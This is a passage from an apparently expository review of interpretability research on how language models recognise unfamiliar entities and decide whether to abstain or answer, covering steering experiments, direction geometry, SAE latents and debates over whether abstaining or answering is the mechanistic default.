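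An experiment on a newer Gemma model, using less extreme edits, gives some support to the idea that familiarity influences abstention. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) asked Gemma-4-12B in Polish about 42 well-known athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. Pushing the residual stream towards "unfamiliar" along a class-mean direction raised refusals about the well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing it the other way lowered refusals about the obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model made up biographies for them.

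The scaling that Brzezinka reports implies that the first edit was about 39% as long as the residual stream and the second about 13%, compared with roughly 200% in the original Gemma experiments. Random directions of equal length never produced a refusal, and at the larger strengths they produced only broken text. The result is therefore better evidence of control than the original steering. Brzezinka's steering also works in both directions, which steering with the Gemma 2 latents did not do reliably.

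Brzezinka's steering result still does not show that the model uses the direction. Brzezinka added the direction at every position, including the reply tokens, and built it from the same athletes used in the test. The study doesn't compare the size of the edits with the natural difference between familiar and unfamiliar names, so even a small edit could push activations outside their natural range along that direction. Brzezinka accepts that showing a natural pathway would require either edits at the prompt tokens alone, on new entities, or a test of whether a name's effect passes through the direction. Che and Li's installation and rescue tests are of this kind, but nobody has yet reported them for Gemma 4.

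## The case that recognising an entity and declining to answer use different directions

Adding a direction that detects unfamiliar names does not always make a model decline to answer. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found several signals in the Gemma 2 2B chat model that distinguished invented entities from real ones almost perfectly. Amplifying some of these signals did not increase refusals, and the detection directions were nearly perpendicular to a direction built to produce refusals. The researchers conclude that detecting an invented entity and declining to answer about it are separate computations.

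The directions for recognising an entity and declining to answer do differ, but recognition can still affect whether the model declines, because later layers can read one direction and write along the other. In the circuit proposed for Claude, the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features have different directions, and an unfamiliar name affects the reply because the "unknown name" features activate the "can't answer" features.

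### Building the directions

Galeone and colleagues used 50 questions about invented entities, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 matched questions about real ones. They read the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, not at the entity token. One of their detection directions is the difference between the mean activations for the two sets of questions.

Galeone and colleagues built the other directions from the model's output vocabulary. To choose the next token, a model multiplies its final residual stream by an unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token. A token becomes more likely as the stream moves in the direction of that token's row. For each direction, they averaged the rows for words that tend to open one kind of reply and subtracted the average of the rows for words that tend to open the opposite kind.

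| Direction | Words added | Words subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Detection (from vocabulary) | I, Unfortunately, There, It, This | The, In, Paris, Tokyo, 1 |
| Refusal | No, cannot, doesn't, I | The, Yes, is, It |

The vocabulary detection direction therefore uses no measurements of how the model processes invented names. It points towards cautious openings, and it counts as a detector because it happens to separate streams for invented entities from those for real ones.

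The researchers compared directions by their cosine, which is the dot product when both have length one. A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are perpendicular. Gemma 2 2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, so two random directions typically have a cosine of about ±1/√2304, or ±0.02.

### Good detectors with weak effects

Each question was scored by a linear probe trained only on the other questions. From layer 5 onward, these probes separated the invented entities from the real ones with an AUROC of 1.000. The results for the individual directions and for one SAE latent varied more.

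| Signal | Invented against real | Effect on replies about invented entities |
|---|---|---|
| Class-mean direction | AUROC 1.000 | Fewer refusals |
| Vocabulary detection direction | AUROC about 1 | Made-up answers fall from about 70% to about 40% |
| SAE latent F15356, layer 22 | Active on 88% of invented, 0% of real | No change in refusals at up to 50 times its activation |
| Refusal direction | AUROC about 0.7 | Refusals rise from 12 to 16 of 20 |

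(The last result is for the part of the refusal direction that is perpendicular to the vocabulary detection direction.)

The cosine between the vocabulary detection direction and the refusal direction was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. The cosine between the class-mean direction and the refusal direction was −0.06. Galeone and colleagues repeated the vocabulary measurement in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and the cosines for the four models ranged from 0.12 to 0.20.

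The layer 22 latent fires on 88% of invented names and no real ones, yet steering with it failed, so selective firing doesn't guarantee that steering will work. This failure doesn't contradict Ferrando and colleagues' result with a different latent in layer 15. The heads that retrieve facts about an entity in this model are in layers 18 and 20, so an edit in layer 22 comes too late to change what they retrieve.

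The class-mean result also depends on where the researchers measured. Che and Li's class-mean direction, built at the entity token in layer 15 of the same model, did change abstention as expected at natural values. At the end of the prompt, the residual stream also carries information the model uses to produce its first word. Galeone and colleagues suspect that their class-mean direction picked up differences in prompt structure.

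### What a cosine of 0.12 means

The word lists alone nearly predict the measured cosine. Both directions add "I" and subtract "The", while "It" is added in one and subtracted in the other. Suppose that all the words had rows of equal length, perpendicular to one another. Each detection word has a weight of 1/5 and each refusal word a weight of 1/4, so the shared words contribute

dot product = 1/20 ("I") + 1/20 ("The") − 1/20 ("It") = 0.05

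The two vectors have lengths √0.4 and √0.5 before normalisation, so their cosine would be 0.05/√0.2, or about 0.11. Real rows aren't exactly perpendicular, and the cosine rises to 0.20 in Llama. Still, these two lists alone would produce a cosine of roughly 0.12, so a value near that needs no explanation in terms of knowledge or refusal. Galeone and colleagues used the same lists for every model, which may be why the results agree so well.

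Their claim that pretraining determines the gap between detection and refusal has the same problem. They base it on the cosine between the two directions, which was 0.1197 in the base version of Gemma 2 2B and 0.1200 in the chat version. But both directions come from the unembedding matrix, so the similar values show only that chat training hardly changed the relevant rows.

The activations changed much more. In the base model, real entities scored 23.2 units higher than invented ones along the vocabulary detection direction, but in the chat model the invented ones scored 49.8 units higher. This direction points towards words such as "Unfortunately", so chat training may have taught the model to move towards a cautious opening when a name is unfamiliar, which would link recognition to declining.

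A low cosine also does not show that two directions represent different things. The two detection directions have a cosine of only 0.11, although both separate invented entities from real ones almost perfectly. If nearly perpendicular directions implied separate computations, Gemma would have two separate computations for detecting the same invented names.

Galeone and colleagues make a related point with a behaviour that is easy to steer. Gemma normally wraps JSON, a data format, in code-block markers. Adding a vocabulary direction in layers 20 to 25 removed the markers from every reply, and the same direction also detected which format the model was about to use. But a separate class-mean detector they built for the format was nearly perpendicular to the direction that controlled the format. They conclude that the cosine between the detecting and controlling directions can't predict whether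 a behaviour is steerable.

Other geometric measures may do better. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found in *Look Before You Steer* that SAE latents with many close neighbours in the dictionary tend to need less steering to increase refusals of harmful requests, although the correlations were moderate.

### How perpendicular directions can be linked

Suppose that a stream has two numbers. The first is high when a name is unfamiliar, and the second makes the model decline. A neuron in a later MLP block reads the first number, subtracts 1, and adds the result to the second number if it is positive:

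new second number = old second number + max(0, first number − 1)

An unfamiliar name that starts at (3, 0) moves to (3, 2), and the model declines. A familiar name at (0.5, 0) stays there, and the model answers. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of zero, yet unfamiliarity completely determines whether the model declines.

The example also shows why the layer matters. Raising the first number before the MLP block makes the model decline, but raising it afterwards has no effect because no later step uses it. Galeone and colleagues amplified their latent in layer 22 of 26. An edit that late has few layers left to act through, so the directions most likely to work are those that directly promote particular words, as their vocabulary directions are built to do.

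### The 15-degree rotation

Galeone and colleagues tried to bridge the gap by combining the two vocabulary directions. They took the part of the refusal direction that is perpendicular to the detection direction and mixed it in at an angle θ:

d_rot = cos θ × d_detection + sin θ × d_perpendicular

At 15 degrees the weights are 0.97 and 0.26, so the new vector is still mostly the detection direction. Its cosine with the refusal direction rises from 0.12 to about 0.37.

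Steering with the rotated direction at a coefficient of 15 raised the refusal rate from 13% to 60% on 30 questions about subtle fakes, such as who signed the "Treaty of Valmora", and from 40% to 73% on 30 questions with obviously invented names. The model wrongly declined only one of 55 questions about real entities. The 95% interval around the 60% figure is wide, about 42% to 75%, but the increase is too large to be explained by chance.

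The experiment doesn't show that the rotation caused the result. The larger test compared the rotated direction with no steering, but not with the unrotated detection direction at the same strength. The smaller test that the researchers used to choose the angle did include that comparison. In that test, Gemma declined 12 of 20 questions about invented entities without steering, 17 with the unrotated direction and 18 with the rotated one. The count stayed between 16 and 18 at every angle up to 90 degrees.

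The supposedly ineffective detection direction therefore produced refusals about as well as any mixture. But Galeone and colleagues used easier questions in the small test, and rotation might matter more on subtle fakes. Until somebody tests the unrotated direction on subtle fakes, the improvement is better evidence that cautious-word directions can make Gemma decline than that the detection direction had to be rotated to control refusals.

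### Llama declines with the same geometry

The cosine between the two directions in Llama 3.2 1B is 0.20, close to Gemma's, but in the comparison Llama declined every question about invented entities and answered questions about real ones. Qwen 2.5 1.5B has a similar cosine and declined about 40% of the questions about invented entities.

Galeone and colleagues interpret this as a double dissociation, which neuropsychologists use to argue that two abilities are separate because each can occur without the other. In their account, Gemma detects without declining, and Llama declines without using the detection direction.

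Llama declines to answer about invented entities and answers about real ones, so information about the difference must reach its reply somehow, as the researchers acknowledge. A real double dissociation would require a model that declined selectively while showing no sign of telling the entities apart, which is hard to imagine. A simpler explanation is that the angle between these two vectors is weak evidence of how a model uses what it detects. The later layers could connect familiarity to declining strongly in Llama and weakly in Gemma, with the same angle in both models.

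Steering results from Llama also suggest that the detection direction is relevant in that model. Subtracting the rotated direction, at only about 6% of the stream's length, made Llama invent answers to 12 of 15 questions about invented entities and damaged none of its 15 answers about real ones. A detection direction nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction can therefore still strongly affect refusals. The result doesn't establish that Llama normally uses this direction, because the edit may have worked simply by making words such as "Unfortunately" less likely.

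### Is the detector reading knowledge or spelling?

A perfect AUROC is less impressive if names like Norlandia look invented. Galeone and colleagues could classify 83% of entities correctly from the length of the name's input embedding alone, before any layer had processed the prompt. Their probes may therefore be partly detecting unusual spelling or rare word pieces. If so, a weak link between detection and declining would be unsurprising, because strange spelling is a poor reason to decline.

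They reply that one attention head also separates well-known real entities from obscure real ones, with an AUROC of 0.993. This is good evidence that the head doesn't just detect made-up words, but the names of well-known entities are also more common in text, so the result can't fully separate familiarity from word frequency.

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) uses better controls in a study of four Polish chat models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Its dataset has 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented entities in each of four categories: athletes, cities, writers and musicians. For athletes, linear probes read at the end of the prompt separated famous from obscure people with AUROCs of 0.998 to 1.000, which invented spellings can't explain because both groups are real.

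The probes also separated obscure athletes from invented ones, with AUROCs of 0.819 to 0.913. A pure measure of familiarity should score little better than 0.5, since the models know almost nothing about either group. So some of the signal comes from how the names are formed, or perhaps from slight familiarity with real surnames.

Brzezinka later estimated how well spelling alone separates real from invented names, using a larger set of Polish names. A classifier given only short letter sequences reached an AUROC of 0.786, while probes on the activations of four models reached 0.859 to 0.934. Spelling is thus a large part of the contrast between real and invented names, so comparisons between famous and obscure real entities are a safer basis for claims about knowledge.

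### A perpendicular direction that controls refusal

The clearest counterexample to the inference from angles is the Gemma-4-12B experiment, in which a familiarity direction moved the refusal rate to 100% or zero. Brzezinka also built a separate refusal direction for that model by taking the average residual stream on questions about obscure and invented athletes that the model refused and subtracting the average on those it answered. The familiarity direction comes from layer 30 of 48 and the refusal direction from layer 44.

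The familiarity and refusal directions have a cosine of −0.14. The familiarity direction points towards "familiar", so the negative sign means that unfamiliarity and refusal are slightly aligned. The magnitude is almost the same as in Gemma 2, where Galeone and colleagues took 0.12 as evidence of separation. Yet steering along the familiarity direction could both raise and lower refusal, while steering along the refusal direction had a much weaker effect. Steering away from refusal lowered the refusal rate on invented athletes from 64% to 31%, but steering towards it added only 5 to 7 percentage points on unfamiliar athletes and had no effect on famous ones.

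A direction can control refusals even when it predicts them poorly. Among the obscure and invented athletes, the familiarity score only weakly predicted which questions Gemma 4 would refuse (AUROC about 0.6). Brzezinka tested whether steering with the familiarity direction would fail on these names, and found that it still worked. One reason may be that almost all the names lie on the unfamiliar side, so small differences between them matter less than moving the whole group to the familiar side.

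A model can represent the same thing along different directions at different layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, class-mean directions for whether a question is answerable have an average cosine of 0.49 across layers 10 to 31. A low cosine between a direction from layer 30 and one from layer 44 might therefore partly reflect the distance between the layers. This is another reason not to treat the angle between two directions as a measure of how closely their functions are connected.

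Detection directions may also control replies in models other than Gemma 4. *Where Confabulation Lives* (Ardoin, Cai and Wunder) reports that simple steering along directions associated with made-up answers about unknown entities can change a model's behaviour with little disruption. Detection directions can clearly control replies in some settings, and a failure in one place in one model is weak evidence that they can't in general.

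### Models that recognise unfamiliar names and answer anyway

Behaviour is stronger evidence than the angles between directions that recognition and declining are separate. Probes of the Bielik models separated famous from invented athletes almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.990 in every model, yet the models almost never declined to answer. Brzezinka found two refusals and one hedged reply in 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of which were about obscure or invented people.

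The prompt asked for an answer in one sentence, which may have discouraged declining. But Gemma-4-12B received the same prompts and declined in all five attempts for 28 of the 42 obscure athletes and 24 of the 42 invented ones, compared with 7 of the famous ones. The difference between the models therefore probably comes from how developers trained them to respond. A familiarity signal makes selective declining possible, but only if the signal affects whether the model answers.

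That connection can also depend on the subject. On a larger set of real entities, Brzezinka found that Gemma-4-12B declined 52% to 64% of the time for the three categories of people, but only 3% for cities. Its activations separate famous from invented cities well, so a lack of recognition probably doesn't explain the difference. Brzezinka suggests that the model has learned to be cautious about biographies in particular. An experimenter who tested only athletes could mistake this caution for a general response to unfamiliar names.

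The Bielik results also separate recognising an entity from being able to describe it accurately. The table counts the famous athletes for whom all five answers were correct. The strict judge's prompt was only a short request to check the facts, while the lenient judge accepted omissions and answers cut off by the length limit.

| Bielik model | Strict judge, out of 42 | Lenient judge, out of 42 |
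|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5B | 2 | 16 |
| 7B | 10 | 24 |
| 11B | 19 | 33 |

Reliability rose steeply with model size, but the familiarity signal was already near its maximum in the smallest model. A 1.5B model can recognise the footballer Robert Lewandowski and still credit him with a title he never won. Probes trained to predict such errors among famous athletes gave inconsistent results. The best had an AUROC of 0.929 in the 11B model, where the error group contained only nine athletes, while another had an AUROC of 0.584 in the smallest model.

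With so many errors about familiar people, a circuit in which recognition suppresses declining would often misfire, however well it detected familiar names.

### Unanswerable questions in Llama 3.1 8B

A similar gap appears when a question has no definite answer. An experiment with the Llama 3.1 8B chat model used 3,369 questions, about a third of which were unanswerable for reasons such as being subjective, hypothetical or about the future. A linear probe at layer 15 separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) of 97.4%, but the model declined only 24% of the unanswerable ones.

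Llama also declined 27% of the answerable questions, so at this level declining had almost no relation to answerability. Among the unanswerable questions, those Llama answered scored slightly more unanswerable on the class-mean direction than those it declined. Probes predicted correct abstention with a balanced accuracy of at most 74.1%.

These results are evidence that Llama can represent a reason to decline without acting on it. They are weaker evidence about familiarity, because an "answerable" question has an answer somewhere, but Llama may not know it, in which case declining is appropriate. A substantive reply to a subjective or hypothetical question can also be sensible, so many of the replies counted as failures may not be errors. Because nobody edited the activations, the experiment can't show whether the answerability direction influences declining.

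### Better than random, but not better calibrated

In Qwen3.6-27B, the largest model tested for an entity latent, detecting whether an entity was known was also easier than usefully controlling the model's behaviour. Vicentino looked for a single SAE latent that separates known from unknown entities across entity types and compared it with two simpler detectors.

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best SAE latent, layer 31 | 0.814 (0.731 to 0.898) |
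| Linear probe, layer 32 | 0.887 (0.823 to 0.941) |
| Class-mean direction | 0.859 |

The intervals overlap, and Vicentino describes the latent as statistically indistinguishable from the probes. The data give no reason to prefer the latent as a detector, though they don't show that it and the probes are equally good. The latent's advantage is that researchers can inspect what activates it.

Steering with this latent alone did not improve calibration (how well refusals match the model's knowledge), but removing 200 latents, about 0.3% of the dictionary, had an effect 4 to 8 standard deviations larger than removing random sets of the same size. The comparison with random sets rules out the possibility that removing any 200 latents would do the same, but it doesn't establish a mechanism for calibration, because it doesn't show whether the effect is an improvement. Removing latents that help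 the model retrieve facts would also have a larger effect than removing random ones, and it would make the model's answers worse.

The rise in wrong answers about known entities suggests this is what happened. Replies that were neither correct nor wrong, presumably mostly refusals, fell from 30% to 23%, so counting only refusals would have suggested an improvement.

The low starting accuracy is also a problem. If Qwen answered only 8% of questions about "known" entities correctly, either the questions were much harder than one would expect from the labels or the model did not really know many of those entities in the relevant sense. An edit improves calibration if it makes Qwen decline more often when it would otherwise be wrong, while preserving its correct answers. With so few correct answers at the start, this test could show the damage but had little ability to detect such an improvement.

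## The dispute over whether abstaining or answering is the default

Lindsey and colleagues concluded that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default and that recognising an entity suppresses this. Two studies from autumn 2026 describe nearly the opposite in open models, where answering seems to come first and abstaining has to override it. Part of the disagreement arises because "default" can mean two things.

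### Two meanings of "default"

A model's behavioural default is whatever it does most often when asked about unknown entities, which you can measure by counting replies. Its mechanistic default is the response its wiring produces when it has no evidence either way about the entity. Claim 2 of the Claude account concerns the mechanistic default, so counting replies can't settle it.

To see why, suppose that a model has two signals. R is 1 if a name registers as familiar and 0 otherwise, and U is 1 if the name registers as unfamiliar and 0 otherwise. The model declines when a score is positive, and there are two ways to compute the score:

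abstain by default: score = 1 − 2R

answer by default: score = 2U − 1

Suppose both models get questions about 100 unknown people, 60 of whose names resemble famous ones and register as familiar, while the other 40 register as unfamiliar. Both wirings give the 60 a score of −1 and the 40 a score of 1, so both models decline 40% of the questions. The first model therefore usually answers questions about unknown people, even though declining is its mechanistic default.

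| R | U | Abstain by default | Answer by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Answers | Answers |
| 0 | 1 | Declines | Declines |
| 0 | 0 | Declines | Answers |
| 1 | 1 | Answers | Declines |

The wirings differ only in the last two rows. Ordinary names may rarely produce these combinations, but an experimenter can create them by deleting one signal or adding the other.

A real model could combine the two as score = b + uU − rR, where u and r are positive weights. The sign of b determines the mechanistic default. In the circuit proposed for Claude, the connections from the chat-format features to the "can't answer" features act as a positive b. Training that makes a model decline more often could raise b, raise u or lower r, and the reply counts wouldn't show which had changed.

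If a model treats every name as unfamiliar until it recognises it, as the Claude graphs suggested, then U = 1 − R. This makes 2U − 1 equal to 1 − 2R, so the two wirings give the same result on every unedited prompt. An experimenter would have to edit U separately from R to distinguish the wirings.

### Predicting a refusal from more than the question

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) examined whether a model's activity just before its reply shows if it will refuse or confabulate (give a confident wrong answer). It studied the chat versions of Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B.

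The main test has 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Of these, 143 concern well-known facts from before the training cutoff, 153 concern obscure facts from before it, and 488 concern later events. The obscure questions are included because without them, the wrong answers would be almost the same set as the answers about later events, and a probe that detected only dates could seem to detect errors. One obscure question is who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. The answer is Rod Steiger, but Qwen confidently gives another name.

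The wording of a question can still reveal its category, since nearly every post-cutoff question mentions a year. Kazei therefore compared the probes with four classifiers that had no access to the model's activations. The first used the words in the question, and the second used simple measurements such as its length and the year it mentions. The third added the subject area to these measurements, and the fourth also added the category (well-known, obscure or post-cutoff). A probe is evidence about the model's internal state only to the extent that it outperforms the best of these classifiers.

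| Model | Probe accuracy, refusals against wrong answers | Best prompt-only classifier | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.4% | 82.0% | +7.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 83.9% | 67.6% | +16.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.8% | 93.6% | +2.2 |

Llama's margin is no larger than the variation between test splits. But Llama refused so often that always guessing "refusal" would have been right 91.9% of the time, which left little room for improvement. Kazei also tested Llama on balanced samples from two public question sets, where the refusal probe beat the best prompt-only classifier by 18.4 points on PopQA and 25.4 points on TriviaQA.

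All three models probably carry a signal of an upcoming refusal that goes beyond the wording of the question. We can't infer the default response from this signal, because the probes read the last token of the prompt, mostly in late layers. By that point, a model would have computed its score whether it answers or abstains by default.

### The latent that writes "As"

Kazei next used a Qwen-Scope SAE to break down the refusal signal in Qwen's last layer. Qwen's refusals nearly always open with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". Latent 2191 raises the logits of "As" and its Chinese equivalents. It is active on every refusal and on 49% of the wrong answers, where its average activation is much lower (93, compared with 268 on refusals).

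Adding this latent's direction, scaled to about half the length of the residual stream vector, made all 30 wrong answers in the test begin like refusals, but only 30% became full refusals. In the rest, Qwen usually gave the refusal-like opening and then answered anyway. For example, the unedited model named Luis Llosa as the director of *Emilia Pérez*, which Jacques Audiard directed. After a push along the probe's direction, it began "As of 2024" and then named Miguel Ángel Martínez.

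Every method of producing the opening gave about the same result on these 30 questions.

| Intervention on Qwen3-1.7B | Wrong answers that became refusals |
|---|---|
| Push along the probe direction | 30% |
| Push along latent 2191 | 30% |
| Push along a direction optimised to produce refusal openings | 30% |
| Force the first word "As", with no edit to the activations | 37% |
| Force the first word "No", with no edit to the activations | 27% |

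The results for the three directions agree, even though the directions are 50 to 81 degrees apart. Kazei takes the agreement as a sign that the whole effect passes through the first token. In Qwen, the design guarantees this because the edit is made after the last layer and at a single position, so it directly affects only the choice of the next token. The rest of the reply is an ordinary continuation of that token. About two thirds of the time, the continuation of "As" was an answer.

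Pushing the other way had a larger effect. A push away from the refusal opening, at 1.2 times the length of the stream, turned 77% of Qwen's refusals into wrong answers and left at least 93% of its correct answers correct. In Gemma, the edit was at layer 19 of 26, so later layers could respond to it. Pushes no longer than the stream turned 30% to 40% of Gemma's wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3% to 20% for random directions.

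Latent 2191 is therefore closely tied to how Qwen words a refusal, but the choice to refuse may happen earlier. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) offers some support for this from other open-weight models. It reports that refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals of harmful requests share a general commitment to refuse, and that features specific to each type emerge sharply only in the final layers.

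### Does Qwen answer by default?

Kazei also searched all 32,768 latents in the dictionary for one that marks wrong answers as latent 2191 marks refusals. The best candidates tracked topics, such as awards, or phrasing and formatting. Kazei concludes that Qwen answers by default, that refusal is a special state triggered by dates after the cutoff, and that a confabulation is an ordinary attempt to answer without the fact. In this account, Gemma 2 and Claude abstain by default. Kazei puts Llama in the same group because it refused 97.5% of the post-cutoff questions that it failed to answer correctly. Post-training would then determine a model's default.

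The missing latent is weak evidence that answering is the default, because a model that abstains by default could lack one too. In Claude, for instance, the "can't answer" features would be off during a confabulation, just as they are during an ordinary answer.

If recognition suppresses declining, some features should be more active on both correct and wrong answers than on refusals. The features Kazei found most characteristic of wrong answers, compared with refusals, are active on both correct and wrong answers. Kazei labels them as attempt and formatting features, which may be right. But the search covered only the last layer, where the SAE captured about half the variance in the activations, so it could easily have missed suppression in earlier layers.

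Qwen's behaviour is better evidence. All 147 of its refusals concerned events after the cutoff, and it gave wrong answers to 156 questions about earlier events. But many of the obscure questions involve famous things, such as the Academy Awards or the American presidency. If a model works like Claude, recognising these could stop it from declining, as may have happened when Claude attributed the wrong paper to Andrej Karpathy.

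Results on PopQA make this explanation less plausible. Qwen3-1.7B declined only 1.7% of 2,264 PopQA questions, although it got only about 16% right. Qwen3-4B declined 1.6%. If these models had a default tendency to decline, something would have to override it on almost every question, including the many they can't answer. That is possible, but nobody has found any sign of such a tendency in Qwen3, and answering by default is the simpler explanation.

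The count of 147 also depends on the definition of refusal. Under Che and Li's definition, rejecting the premise counts as abstention even when the premise is true. Some of the 147 replies are false denials, such as the claim that there is no United States Attorney General as of February 2025. Qwen3-1.7B itself judged the replies, and a stricter grader with web search reclassified 38 of them as wrong answers.

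### Llama, Gemma and the effect of post-training

The 97.5% figure for Llama measures behaviour, and a model that answers by default could reach the same rate if it had a sensitive detector for recent dates. The rate also varies greatly with the questions asked.

| Share of questions declined | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-cutoff questions not answered correctly | 37.4% | 55.2% | 97.5% |
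| All PopQA questions | 1.7% | 5 replies or fewer | 62.9% |
| All TriviaQA questions | 1.2% | 5 replies or fewer | 31.5% |

Kazei's counts also imply that Llama declined 25 (44%) of the 57 pre-cutoff questions it did not answer correctly. So Llama, unlike Qwen, does decline when a question has no recent date, though much less consistently than when it has one. Llama's twelve wrong answers to post-cutoff questions all began like refusals, with words such as "I'm not aware of", before it went on to answer.

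Gemma doesn't fit well in the group that abstains by default. It declined over half of the post-cutoff questions it failed but almost no questions in PopQA and TriviaQA, where even Qwen declined a few dozen. Kazei places Gemma in that group based on Ferrando and colleagues' work, but their unedited model declined only some of the questions about unknown entities (33% when Che and Li repeated the test). These rates don't rule out a default drive to abstain in Gemma, but they give no reason to assume one.

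The argument about post-training has more evidence behind it. The three models had nearly the same overall accuracy on the 784 questions (30% to 32%), so their different refusal rates don't simply reflect how much they know. Size doesn't explain the gap either, since Qwen3-4B is larger than Llama 3.2 3B and hardly ever declined PopQA questions. Meta's report on Llama 3 describes a training stage that generates refusals for questions the model had answered confidently but incorrectly. Kazei found nothing similar in the Qwen3 and Gemma reports, although Google did include data that encourages refusals in Gemma 2's training.

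Post-training is therefore a plausible cause of the different rates. But the model families also differ in their pretraining data and architecture, and Kazei acknowledges that the comparison can't separate their effects from those of post-training. A better experiment would apply two post-training recipes to the same base model. Even then, a change in the refusal rate wouldn't show that the mechanistic default had changed, because training can also alter how strongly a model responds to unfamiliarity.

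### Early commitment and late correction

Nguyen and colleagues make a different case that answering comes first. They measure a model's choice with a commit-abstain margin, which they compute from the logits for the first token of the reply:

margin = highest logit among all other tokens − highest logit among the abstention tokens

The abstention tokens are 17 words that begin a decline, such as "Sorry", "Unfortunately" and "I". A margin of zero or more means the model leans towards answering. The margin's sign matched the full reply in 97.6% of cases across ten chat models, but the word list would need changing for other models. For example, it omits "As", so the margin would count most of Qwen3-1.7B's refusals as answers.

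Because every component adds its output to the residual stream, the margin splits into a sum of contributions:

contribution of a component = component's output · (row for the top answer token − row for the top abstention token)

The rows come from the unembedding matrix, and the calculation holds the final normalisation fixed. In one case, Llama 3.2 3B answered "Yes" to an open research question about monitoring people with multiple sclerosis. The margin was +7.94. A single MLP block in layer 19 contributed +8.27, and the other contributions nearly cancelled each other out.

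Nguyen and colleagues tested which components matter by giving each candidate a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then continued the training twice, once with added pressure to open every gate and once with added pressure to close them. If a component makes little difference, its gate opens or closes according to the pressure. A component whose gate stays open under pressure to close is "commitment-promoting", and one whose gate stays closed under pressure to open is "abstention-promoting".

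The two groups together made up between 2.0% and 11.8% of a model's components, with a median of 5.2%. These shares are low partly because the researchers tested only 72 to 87 promising candidates in each model. But when they quadrupled the number of candidates in three models, they found only one to three more components, so the low figure is probably real.

In all ten models, the components that promote commitment tend to come earlier than those that promote abstention. By 70% of the way through the layers, they outnumber the abstention-promoting components by a ratio of 1.2 to 7.3, depending on the model. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models build up a commitment to answer and then correct it late, often too weakly. On average, the margin still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

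### Removing and amplifying the components

The names "commitment-promoting" and "abstention-promoting" are misleading. Training opens a component's gate when its average contribution is larger on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, even if both contributions have the same sign. Suppose a component contributes 0 on answerable questions and −2 on unanswerable ones. The difference is +2, so its gate opens and it can count as commitment-promoting, even though its only effect is to push the model to abstain. Nguyen and colleagues give the reverse example of a component that contributes +0.3 on answerable questions and +1.5 on unanswerable ones. It counts as abstention-promoting but pushes the model to answer in both cases.

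This may explain a result they call counterintuitive. When they removed the commitment-promoting components, the models switched from abstaining to answering on 31.7% of all test questions and from answering to abstaining on only 3.4%. The models also became worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. You would expect both effects if the removed components included some that detect unanswerable questions and push for abstention.

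When the abstention-promoting components were removed, models switched from abstaining to answering on 17.1% of questions and from answering to abstaining on 7.8%. The net shift toward answering fits the components' label, but Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4 mini account for more than half of the switches to answering. In four of the ten models, the removal produced more new abstentions than new answers.

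Amplification fits the labels better. Nguyen and colleagues multiplied the components' outputs by up to three and counted two kinds of error.

| Components amplified | Abstains on answerable questions | Answers unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Commitment-promoting | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Abstention-promoting | 41.5% | 19.7% |

Scaling the commitment-promoting components by factors of 10 to 1,000 nearly eliminated wrongful abstention, but scaling the abstention-promoting components did not eliminate wrongful answers. The researchers take this as evidence that the abstention signal is too weak on its own. I would put little weight on the results at the extreme factors.

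In Llama 3.2 3B, tripling the abstention-promoting outputs cut the rate of wrongful answers from 33.7% to 22.8%, but multiplying them by 1,000 brought it back to 33.2%, probably because so large an edit disrupted the later layers.

### Why late correction is compatible with either default

The order of the components doesn't show which behavior is the mechanistic default. If a late MLP block pushed every reply towards an apology unless recognition switched it off, the model would abstain by default, but the block would look like a late correction in this analysis. Claude's graph for Michael Batkin had a similar competition between the sports features and the "can't answer" features.

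The margin may also exaggerate the early commitment, because every token outside the list of 17 counts as an answer, including common openings such as "The". An early layer that only makes an ordinary sentence more likely would seem to support answering, even if its effect is unrelated to whether the model knows the answer.

Another reason for caution is that none of the three datasets tests entity familiarity. Two of them ask questions about a supplied text that doesn't contain the answer. One passage describes a Scottish election in which many of Labour's key figures lost their seats, and the question asks whose key figures returned. A model can recognise every party in the passage and still have good reason to decline. According to the Claude account, recognising them might even make the model more likely to answer.

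Nguyen and colleagues compare abstention policies. The table gives the percentages of unanswerable and answerable questions, in that order, on which the margin favoured abstaining, averaged over the three datasets.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 (4B, 9B) | 66% / 27% | 89% / 45% |
| Gemma 3 (4B, 12B) | 59% / 25% | 74% / 16% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B | 68% / 39% | 79% / 45% |
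| Ministral 3 (3B, 14B) | 76% / 29% | 64% / 9% |
| Phi-4 (mini, 14B) | 68% / 21% | 84% / 37% |

Qwen 3.5 9B favoured abstaining on unanswerable questions more often than any other model here, whereas the small Qwen3 models almost never declined PopQA questions. Both the models and the questions differ, so we can't tell which explains the gap. But rarely abstaining is not a fixed trait of the Qwen family.

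### Which results conflict with the Claude account

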